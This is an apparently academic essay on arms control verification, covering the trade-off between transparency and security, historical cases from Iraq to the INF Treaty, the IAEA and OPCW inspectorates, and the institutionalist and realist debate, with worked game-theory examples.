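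Inspectors could have done better, but only by searching the places where Saddam lived. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

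Coe and Vaynman, who draw much of this from research by Gregory Koblentz, conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the inspections and there would have been no war. The first claim is more plausible than the second. The United States wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm him, so a clean report might not have satisfied it.

The case also departs from the model, in which both states know how much an inspection would expose. American officials largely failed to see why Saddam feared the inspectors and drew the wrong conclusion from his refusals. Their mistake made agreement even harder than the trade-off alone would have.

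### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. Spies might miss a small excess of tonnage, but that hardly mattered. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore did not provide for inspections, and they held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

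Armies and air forces were different because civilians and civilian factories could quickly join the war effort. A country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice, and a plant that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have kept track of this, as they already had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. British and French officials both thought that supervision had worked.

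Britain would not accept inspectors on its own territory. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if inspectors revealed the shortage, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials did not want Japan to learn too much about their defences in the Philippines. France would not sign without inspections, so there was no agreement.

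This is probably the best of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The same governments were negotiating over different weapons in the same years, so differences in how much they trusted each other cannot easily explain why they limited battleships but not bombers. Governments may instead have wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, but in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the British and American records. Negotiators could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each country tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive. Cost is harder to rule out as an explanation, because battleships were exceptionally expensive and governments may have tried harder to limit weapons where limits would save the most money.

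The treaties also show that verification does little once a government no longer wants an agreement. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits after political changes at home, and the arms race resumed even though everyone could see what they were doing.

### Satellites and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately disliked them too, because inspectors might learn how US warheads were designed, but they saw no other way to check Soviet compliance.

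In 1972 the two governments nevertheless signed SALT I, a rather similar agreement. (The appendix misdates it to 1979, the year of SALT II.) Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's forces without entering its territory. The terms of the agreement support this. The earlier proposal had covered the missiles themselves, but in SALT I negotiators limited silos and submarines because satellites could photograph those and not the missiles inside.

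Satellites may have been necessary for SALT I, but Moscow also had much less to lose from a ceiling in 1972 than in 1964. According to the appendix, the Soviet Union opposed the 1964 proposal partly because a freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. Its forces grew considerably over the next eight years.

### The two rounds of INF talks

Satellites could not verify limits on the intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty later abolished, because these were smaller than the missiles in silos and travelled on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the demand, which it saw as a way to find out the strengths and weaknesses of all its weapons.

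American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same right to enter American plants working on stealth aircraft and radar. Critics inside the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would have let the inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

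Engineering provided part of the solution. The Soviet Union made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same plant as the SS-25, which it would allow. The missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American experts designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister. This let inspectors check for banned missiles without learning how the permitted one worked. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed, which suggests that both sides paid close attention to the limits on what inspectors could see.

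The treaty provided for this kind of permanent monitoring at one production site in each country. Inspectors would also check the initial declarations, watch the destruction of the missiles, confirm the closure of bases and make visits at short notice. Washington knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but accepted this risk to keep Soviet inspectors away from its own secrets.

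Soviet leaders were also rethinking the risks of inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Akhromeyev objected that inspections of forces in Europe would expose the disorganised state of Soviet divisions and let foreigners "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that the army was protecting itself from embarrassment and that inspections would barely alter the military balance. In 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed letting inspectors inside missile factories, which went further than Washington wanted. Coe and Vaynman suspect, however, that some of the Soviet offers were bluffs.

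The comparison shows that engineers and negotiators can make the trade-off less severe, but not that the trade-off decided the outcome, because the Soviet leadership also changed between the two rounds. Gorbachev may have judged inspections harmless because he had come to think better of Reagan, in which case trust would help explain the outcome.

### What the cases can support

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state, and included both successes and failures. The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. From this they infer that the trade-off is responsible for a substantial share of all failures to control arms. But the figure measures the size of these races and doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. A government may reject a deal for several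 reasons at once, and the archives seldom show which was decisive.

Another risk is judging how severe the trade-off was by whether a treaty followed, which would make it look mild wherever one did. Coe and Vaynman avoid this by relying on what officials wrote at the time. In a 1951 estimate, for instance, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but reveal more about the United States.

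The diplomatic record should be read more cautiously. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Such a failed negotiation is weak evidence about the trade-off, since one side may never have wanted the deal. The cases show that governments knew about the problem and that it affected which weapons they limited and how, but how often it was the main obstacle remains uncertain.

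### Political upheaval as an opening

The trade-off changes slowly, as satellites improve or engineers build a better scanner, so it cannot easily explain why rivals sign in one year and not the year before. Vaynman (2026) looks for the answer in domestic politics. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or a wave of protest in one state makes other governments less sure that it will keep behaving as it has. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty, which political scientists usually expect to cause conflict, also makes arms control more likely, by two routes she calls hedging and risking.

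Hedging happens when states that had expected each other to cooperate, and had relied on informal restraint, begin to have doubts. They put the understanding in writing and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Risking happens when upheaval makes cooperation seem possible between states that had signed nothing because they expected each other to cheat. They may try an agreement, but only with intensive verification.

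A calculation with invented numbers shows how the same reasoning can lead to either route. Suppose North gains 10 from an agreement if South complies. If South cheats, North loses 12 with no monitoring, 5 with light monitoring and 1 with intensive monitoring, because closer monitoring lets North discover the cheating sooner. Light monitoring reduces North's result by 0.6, through money spent and secrets exposed, and intensive monitoring reduces it by 2.5. The table gives North's average result. Without any restraint, North gets 0.

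| North's belief that South will comply | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | North's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.90 | 8.65 | 6.95 | Informal restraint |
| 60% | 1.20 | 3.40 | 3.10 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 40% | −3.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Intensively monitored agreement |
| 5% | −10.90 | −4.85 | −2.95 | No agreement |

Hedging is a move from the first row to the second, and risking is a move from the last row to the third. In both cases, North becomes less certain about South, which leads to a formal agreement. The calculation leaves out deterrence, although closer monitoring would also make South less likely to cheat.

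Vaynman writes that an opportunity for agreement can arise "without trust that the adversary is a good actor". This holds in the third row, where North still thinks South will probably cheat. But if trust is a probability, as in Kydd's definition, North's trust has risen from 5 to 40 per cent. Intensive verification reduces the trust an agreement needs, but not to zero, because verification imposes its own burdens and a state will not accept them for a deal it is sure will fail.

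The INF talks are Vaynman's main example of risking. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met in Miami to discuss the unfinished treaty. The level of verification was at the top of their list, and they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to accept limits. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible, whereas Kydd and Wheeler emphasise growing confidence in Gorbachev and Reagan. The two accounts are compatible if Washington had moved from near-certain suspicion to real doubt, because an optimist would call that change the beginning of trust.

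Vaynman also tests the theory statistically, with a dataset of agreements between adversaries. Vaynman uses logistic regression on pairs of states to estimate whether political volatility made a pair more likely to sign an agreement. Measures of volatility include changes of leader or cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes. Further models estimate how much monitoring the agreements contain, accounting for the states' earlier relations.

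Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the research, covers agreements from 1816 to 2007. It finds that leadership change and public unrest both make an agreement more likely after controlling for other causes, and that their effect on monitoring depends on the two states' previous relations. Its abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. There were only about 225 agreements in three centuries, so even a large proportional increase would leave an agreement unlikely in any given year. An economic crisis could also bring down a government and lead its successor to save money on weapons, which would produce the same pattern without any change in rivals' beliefs.

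Signing an agreement also does not guarantee that it will restrain states for long. One of Vaynman's examples of hedging is the Lahore Declaration, which India and Pakistan signed in February 1999 after both countries had changed leaders. Within a few months they were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir.

### Judging a breach and answering it

The most common objection to relying on verification is that rivals must first agree to be verified, which already takes some trust, as Wheeler and colleagues argue in the case of the INF Treaty. Coe and Vaynman's model partly answers this objection. If monitoring reveals too little for a rival to gain much by exploiting it, a state can admit inspectors without trusting the rival's motives. But no government can calculate precisely how much monitoring is safe. The Politburo had to guess how the Americans would use what they saw, which was partly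 a judgement about American motives.

A state can also withdraw its consent later. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would no longer take part in New START's verification and consultation arrangements (Congressional Research Service, 2023). In the model's terms, this was open rather than secret defection. The United States knew about it immediately, but the inspections did not resume.

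Evidence of cheating is also seldom as clear as in the model, where an innocent state never sets off an alarm. Coe and Vaynman accept that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state that complied might still be punished. Suppose monitoring detects real cheating with a probability of 0.27 a month, as in the earlier example, and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of months without cheating. An honest state then has a 70 per cent chance of facing at least one accusation within five years.

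How North should interpret an alarm depends on what it already believed. If it had put the chance that South was cheating that month at 5 per cent, an alarm should raise its estimate to about 42 per cent. If it had started at 50 per cent, the same alarm should raise it to 93 per cent. A month without an alarm does little to reassure a government already convinced that its rival is cheating, since an estimate of 90 per cent falls only to 87 per cent.

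American intelligence on Iraq went wrong in roughly this way. Analysts knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so they were not surprised to find no direct evidence of active weapons programmes. In 2002 they concluded, mostly from presumption, that the programmes continued. Better monitoring makes prior beliefs matter less, but the trade-off limits how good monitoring can become. Trust may therefore matter a good deal in judging the evidence, even when states have designed an agreement to work without trust.

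A government that is certain of a breach must still decide what to do. In the model, North punishes South because at that point punishment is its best option. A real government may hesitate to publish its evidence, because that could show the other side how to hide better. It may also fear that proof of one state's cheating will encourage others to cheat.

States could ease several of these difficulties by giving the access to a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, since the rival would learn nothing else. But both sides must then trust the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman note that a state may fear that the inspectorate will keep quiet about its rival's cheating, or that the rival will place spies among the staff, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

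## The view that institutions make states predictable to one another

A multilateral institution is a standing set of rules, meetings or agencies that three or more states share, such as an inspectorate. *After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, is the standard statement of institutionalism, the case for such institutions.

Keohane accepts the realist premises that states look after themselves and answer to no higher authority. He argues that selfish governments would still want common rules and regular meetings, because without them they miss bargains that would benefit everyone. Many realists infer from the same premises that cooperation must be rare. Keohane's book is about trade, money and oil among rich market economies, so applying his argument to weapons means extending it to governments that have much more to lose if a partner cheats.

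### Information, rules and reputation

Keohane borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. The owner of a used car knows whether it is sound, but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer less than a good car is worth, and owners of good cars refuse to sell, so sales that both sides wanted never happen. A government that sincerely offers to limit its drones is like the owner of a good car. Its rival cannot tell whether the offer is sincere, and will either refuse it or insist on safeguards that make the deal unattractive.

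Institutions can reduce this problem by giving states agreed standards for judging each other's conduct, a place to discuss it, and a staff that provides the same information to every member. They also make negotiation easier, since governments do not have to settle the basic rules again for each new question. It follows that secrecy puts a government at a disadvantage. Keohane points out that outsiders find it easier to believe a government whose decisions they can observe, so the leaks that American officials often complain about can make their government more credible.

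Rules also define what counts as a breach. If North and South have no agreement and South buys its 501st drone, North can only guess what the purchase means. If they have agreed to a limit of 500, South has broken a promise, and other states may hesitate to accept its promises on other matters. In Keohane's example from trade, a government wants to protect its makers of nuts and bolts with an import quota. The quota would violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and other members might respond by closing their markets to that country's semiconductors.

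Defining a breach is harder for military AI. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) say the spread of digital technology has reopened the question of what counts as an "arm". They hope arms control could reduce the risk of accidental war through greater predictability and transparency, but think states are unlikely to negotiate a single treaty on military AI soon.

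Keohane expects reputation to do more than enforcement to make states follow an institution's rules, because a government that breaks its word will find it harder to make agreements later. He does not expect institutions to enforce their rules as a government would, and by the time he wrote, GATT members had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without success. He notes that reputation restrains a government only when others can see what it does. It therefore works less well for weapons than for tariffs, because a state can hide a weapons programme but a tariff is public. Information is thus probably the most valuable thing an institution supplies for arms control.

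### The repeated game

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows why information matters. Suppose North and South decide every year whether to keep to their limit. A state gets 2 if it cheats while the other complies, 1 if both comply and 0 if both cheat. If either discovers that the other has cheated, it never complies again. As before, δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year.

If South always complies, it gets 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If it cheats and North finds out after one round, it gets 2 and then nothing. South therefore complies if

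1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which gives δ ≥ 0.5.

If North needs two rounds to find out, South collects the 2 twice, and the condition becomes

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + 2δ, which gives δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71.

With a delay of n rounds, δⁿ must be at least 0.5.

| Rounds before North discovers cheating | Lowest δ at which South complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

An inspectorate helps by shortening the delay before cheating is noticed. If South's δ is 0.8, it will cheat when North needs four years to notice but comply when inspectors reduce this to three, even though its motives are the same. If a state could cheat through a software change that outsiders would never discover, no δ below 1 would be high enough to make it comply.

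Linking issues can also lead a state to keep to a limit it would otherwise break. Suppose that exploiting the other side's restraint on drones is worth 3 instead of 2, and that δ is 0.65. Complying with the drone limit is then worth 1/0.35, or 2.86, so South cheats. Now add a trade agreement with the original payoffs, and suppose that cheating on either agreement ends both. Complying with both is worth 5.71, while the most South can gain by cheating is 3 + 2 = 5, from breaking both at once, so South complies with both.

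Both calculations depend on a threat that governments might not carry out. Permanent punishment also hurts the state that imposes it, and after a few years North would be tempted to negotiate a new agreement. If South expects this, the threat will deter it less. Robert Axelrod, who studied milder strategies such as repeating the other side's last move, later worked with Keohane on the problem. Their article *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) concludes that the success of reciprocity depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions in which states negotiate.

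### The nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material quickly. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty first declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It then keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors compare these with what they can count, weigh and sample. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

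The agency bases its timetable on how quickly a state could make a bomb. Its traditional goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, the goal is a year. If the inspectors cannot account for some material, the director general reports to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. Any serious punishment must come from the Council or from individual governments.

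Iraq's case revealed a large gap in this system. The country had been a party to the treaty since 1969, and inspectors had found its accounts of declared material accurate. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraqi scientists had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, a site the agency visited regularly, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

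The agency responded by looking for what states had not declared. In 1992 its Board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and told states to report a new plant when they decided to build it, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors began wiping surfaces to find traces of enriched uranium, and using satellite images and intelligence from governments. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and admit inspectors to more places, often at a day's notice. Most states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

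The new approach soon produced a result in North Korea, where laboratory samples in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the Board referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994, but the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, more than a decade after the inspectors' warning. In the repeated game, discovery leads automatically to punishment, but the other governments could not agree on a punishment that would work and whose risks they would accept.

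### The chemical inspectorate

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks of chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the declarations, watch weapons being destroyed, and visit civilian factories. Any member may also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The organisation's Executive Council handles suspected breaches, and members can take grave cases to the United Nations.

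In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons stockpile. By then, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that member states had declared. No other inspectorate has overseen the destruction of such a large declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction.

Syria was a harder case. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a plan that Washington and Moscow agreed, Syria joined the convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries shipped them out and finished destroying them in early 2016. But inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and chemical attacks continued. United Nations and OPCW investigators blamed Syrian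 government forces for several of them, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

Russia then used its veto in the Security Council to end the joint investigation. Members of the convention voted in 2018 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps made Syria's guilt harder to deny but did not force Syria to give up its remaining weapons. A Syrian government promised to help the inspectors find what was left only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The inspectorate had still removed a very large quantity of poison during a civil war. Like the nuclear agency in Iraq, it was much better at dealing with what a government declared than at finding what it hid.

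### A private forum for disputes

A government may find it easier to correct a breach if its rival has not publicly denounced the breach. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with the SALT agreements and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Their delegations met in Geneva, usually twice a year. The commission had only two members, so it was not a multilateral institution, but it did similar work. Either side could raise a concern and ask for an explanation, and both kept the discussions confidential. The commission employed no inspectors and could not rule on disputes.

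In 1973, for example, the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles. The Soviet side replied that they were underground control posts, and American intelligence later accepted this. Soviet delegates complained that the shelters American crews had put over missile silos during building work blocked the view from satellites, and the Americans eventually changed the practice. In both cases, the commission helped one side interpret something real that its satellites had recorded.

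*Great strategic debate*, an article in *Foreign Policy*, recommends diplomacy in which governments raise doubts routinely and confidentially, and look for practical solutions. It also warns that stressing compliance will fail unless both sides value arms control.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed such early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inside could help guide a missile defence. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, and years of private discussion changed nothing. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the United States then told Moscow that "it will be impossible to conclude any future agreements" on strategic weapons or missile defence until the Soviet Union had verifiably corrected the violation.

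In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. George Perkovich's essay on the future of nuclear arms control, *No Losers*, cites the case as a violation that Moscow later corrected. A 1990 American government report attributed progress of this kind to Washington's firmness. That is plausible, but the government was judging its own policy, and Gorbachev wanted better relations anyway. The case fits Keohane's account of linkage quite well. The commission gave the two governments a place to argue, but Moscow seems to have acted because it wanted further agreements.

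### The price of membership

Institutions may also help states tell which potential partners are trustworthy before cooperation begins. In a 2001 article on the enlargement of NATO, Kydd argued that strict membership conditions can separate cooperative states from the rest. Suppose that joining is worth 10 to a state that wants peace with its neighbours and 4 to one that still hopes to take their land. If meeting the conditions means giving up something worth 7 to either state, only the peaceful one will join. Existing members can therefore learn something about a state's motives from its willingness to meet the conditions.

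In the 1990s, NATO expected candidates to settle disputes with their neighbours, respect minorities and put their armed forces under civilian control. Hungary and Romania, which had long quarrelled over the Hungarian minority in Romania, signed a treaty in 1996 that confirmed their border. In Kydd's earlier theory of reassurance, a state's first step had to be just the right size because a rival could exploit it. Meeting NATO's conditions is less dangerous, since a state can settle a border dispute without leaving itself open to attack.

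But an institution that admits only trustworthy states does nothing to reassure the states it excludes. Kydd recognised that NATO's enlargement could build trust among its members while damaging trust between them and Russia. The problem is worse for arms control, because the states that most need inspection are often those that would refuse to accept demanding conditions for membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead set entry requirements low enough for nearly every state to join, and it offered members help with civilian nuclear technology. Iraq could therefore join and benefit from membership while violating the treaty.

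### The selection objection

Most states keep most of their treaties. Keohane quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin to this effect, and later scholars found high compliance in many fields with little use of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept these findings but doubt that they reveal much about the power of institutions. States can choose treaties that are easy to keep, they argue, just as a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may still make few mistakes if it chooses easier music.

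Downs and colleagues argue that the right test of a treaty is its depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster, so they need heavier punishment. In their example, two countries would otherwise set tariffs of 100 per cent. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, punishment lasting two periods can sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

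The arms agreements of the 1970s support their argument. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have allowed the number of land-based missiles with several warheads to rise by 40 per cent between its signing and 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Complying took little discipline because the terms matched what the governments already planned to do.

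Later agreements fit the argument less well. The INF Treaty abolished a class of missiles, and the first START treaty cut delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, yet neither provided for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union's political system had disappeared, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This reply is reasonable for START, which came into force after the Soviet collapse, but weaker for the INF Treaty, because the Soviet government signed it four years before the collapse and carried out most of the destruction itself. A better explanation in their terms may be that Gorbachev no longer wanted the missiles enough to be tempted to cheat.

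Abram and Antonia Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues criticise, think that most treaty breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changed conditions, and that governments should treat them as problems to solve together. The Washington Naval Treaty fits this account poorly because, although some of its terms were vague, Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Its cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent heavier than announced. American officials missed most Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those they knew of. But the treaty had no inspectors, so it provides little evidence of what they could have achieved.

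The destruction of chemical weapons partly supports both sides. Congress ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in the 1980s, before the convention existed, so much of that stockpile would probably have been destroyed without it. Russia declared the largest stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, and needed foreign money and equipment to destroy it. Both countries missed the final 2012 deadline, largely because the work was expensive and difficult, as the Chayeses would expect. Syria gave up most of its declared chemicals under threat of attack, as Downs and colleagues would expect, and cheated when the threat receded.

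The clearest evidence that the design of a rule can change behaviour comes from shipping. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were between three and more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which make most discharges unnecessary. The tanks were expensive, yet the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found almost perfect compliance. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks and could detain it if it did not. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

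Downs and colleagues cite the case to show that punishment matters, but the new rule also let officials detect a breach before the ship sailed. The effects of punishment and early detection are hard to separate, because detention would have been useless if inspectors could not tell which ships to detain. States drafting limits on weapons could learn from this that a rule about visible equipment is easier to enforce than a rule about conduct far from any observer. It is less clear that military software has a feature inspectors could check as easily as a ship's ballast tanks.

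The selection objection also does not account for one benefit of a shallow treaty. Suppose South would have stopped at 500 drones without any agreement, but North could not be sure of this and was preparing for 800. Downs and colleagues would call a verified limit of 500 shallow because it would not change South's plans, but it would still let North buy fewer weapons. Institutionalists have this kind of predictability in mind, and figures on South's compliance do not measure it.

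A high rate of compliance can also hide unpredictable behaviour. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later the nuclear agreement with Iran, while Russia and Iran were complying. The ABM Treaty allowed either side to leave at six months' notice, so a record of violations would not include the US withdrawal. Perkovich reports that many countries now doubt whether the United States is a trustworthy partner. Realists such as John Mearsheimer would add that powerful states stay in institutions only while it suits them.

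### From reliance to trust

If a state behaves predictably for long enough, its rivals may come to trust it. But good behaviour under inspection doesn't reveal the state's motive. Chayes (2006) describes reassurance and deterrence as the two functions of verification, and a clean report is consistent with either. South may have complied because it never wanted more drones, or because it expected North to catch it cheating.

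Better deterrence makes a hostile state more predictable but leaves other states with less evidence about its motives. Suppose North thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that South is benign, and inspectors would notice every breach. A benign state avoids any breach in 98 per cent of years, and a hostile state that fears discovery does so in 95 per cent. Ten clean years should then raise North's trust that South is benign only to 37 per cent. If a hostile state feared discovery less, and so complied in only 80 per cent of years, the same record would raise it to 77 per cent.

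Institutions might build trust in other ways. Keohane describes officials from different governments who meet so often that they exchange frank opinions and sometimes confidential papers, though he is writing about allies and trading partners. Perkovich thinks that arms control and political relations can strengthen each other. If so, an agreement based at first only on reliance could give governments time to find that their interests have changed.

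Argentina and Brazil are perhaps the most hopeful example. Both had secret uranium enrichment plants in the 1980s. In 1991 they founded a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. The agency still operates, and neither country now appears to fear that the other will build a bomb. However, civilian governments had replaced military rule in both countries by 1985, and their presidents had visited each other's secret plants before the agency existed. The inspections probably helped preserve trust that had begun with political change.

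## The view that rivalry sets the limits of arms control

Realists, who see competition for power as the main influence on states, think rivals usually settle their differences before they accept inspections, as Argentina and Brazil did. In their view, better political relations make arms control possible, and treaties and inspectorates have little effect of their own.

### Offensive realism

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions. No authority stands above states, and every state has some capacity to attack. No state can be certain of another's intentions. States want above all to survive, and they plan rationally for it, though with imperfect information. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power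 over others as they can, because the strongest state is the safest. This realism is called "offensive" because it holds that states keep seeking more power, whereas defensive realists think that states mostly try to preserve the existing balance of power.

The theory can apply even if most states have good intentions, because a peaceful state cannot prove beyond doubt that it is peaceful, and it may not stay peaceful. Reassurance of the kind Gorbachev offered helps with the first problem but does little about the second. Suppose North knew that South's present government was peaceful, and put the chance of a hostile one replacing it at 3 per cent a year. The chance of at least one hostile government would be 26 per cent over ten years and 60 per cent over thirty years, roughly the working life of a submarine. If North gives up its submarines now, it is trusting South's future governments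 as well as the present one.

In Keohane's theory of institutions, cheating is the main obstacle to cooperation. Mearsheimer, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Grieco, adds that states also care about who gains more. Suppose a limit on drones would save North 3 and South 5, and South could spend its larger saving on missiles. If North subtracts k for each unit South gains, it values the agreement at 3 − 5k and signs only if k is at most 0.6. If each side gained 4 and South weighed North's gains the same way, both would sign for any k up to 1. If k were above 1, no division of the savings would satisfy both.

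Cheating worries realists too, because a state that loses a war to a cheat may never get the chance to retaliate.

Mearsheimer cites three studies of economic relations among rich allies as evidence that governments compare gains. One, on global communications, found that states worried a great deal about how they would divide the gains and hardly at all about cheating. If allies worry this much about dividing gains, rivals might worry more. However, he accepts in a footnote that fear for survival can hardly explain why allies worry. The studies therefore show that governments compare gains, but give little support to his explanation of why they do.

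Offensive realists accept that rivals can make arms control agreements that roughly match the distribution of power and deal with the fear of cheating. Mearsheimer gives the superpowers' treaties as examples. SALT I fits quite well, since it left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers and the United States with more warheads, much as before. The INF Treaty fits less well, because the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. A realist could reply that the American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach most of the United States. That may be right, but if the theory can explain both equal and unequal bargains afterwards, it is difficult to test.

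### The institutionalist reply

Keohane and Martin (1995) replied to Mearsheimer in the same journal with *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*. They point out that he forecast in 1990 that NATO might well fall apart without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would weaken. Five years later both were expanding. They also ask why governments would invest so much money and prestige in institutions that make no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation is that American leaders dislike realism and prefer more hopeful theories, but this fits awkwardly with his assumption that states plan rationally.

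Keohane and Martin argue mainly that, under uncertainty, a state that always prepares for the worst accepts a poorer result on average to avoid a terrible one. With better information, it can gain more from cooperation. Realists have long valued intelligence, so Keohane and Martin think they should also value institutions that provide information. The students in Yoder and Haynes's experiment were more suspicious than the odds justified, as a realist would expect, but their suspicion cost them money.

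Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that the theory treats national survival as an absolute goal. But governments accept small risks to their security whenever they spend money on schools instead of missiles. A 3 per cent annual chance that a neighbour will turn hostile is a good reason to keep some weapons in reserve, but not necessarily a reason to refuse every limit on arms.

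Keohane and Martin accept that relative gains sometimes matter, and argue that institutions can then be especially useful, because states can adjust the terms if they can see how much each is gaining. Keohane and Martin also cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains have little effect on cooperation among more than two states. The drone agreement illustrates why if there is a third state, East, which gains nothing from it, and North compares its own gain with the average of the other two. North now values the agreement at 3 − 2.5k and signs if k is at most 1.2, twice the earlier limit, because signing puts it ahead of East. But if South and East would fight side by side, North has to add their gains instead of averaging them, and the limit falls back to 0.6.

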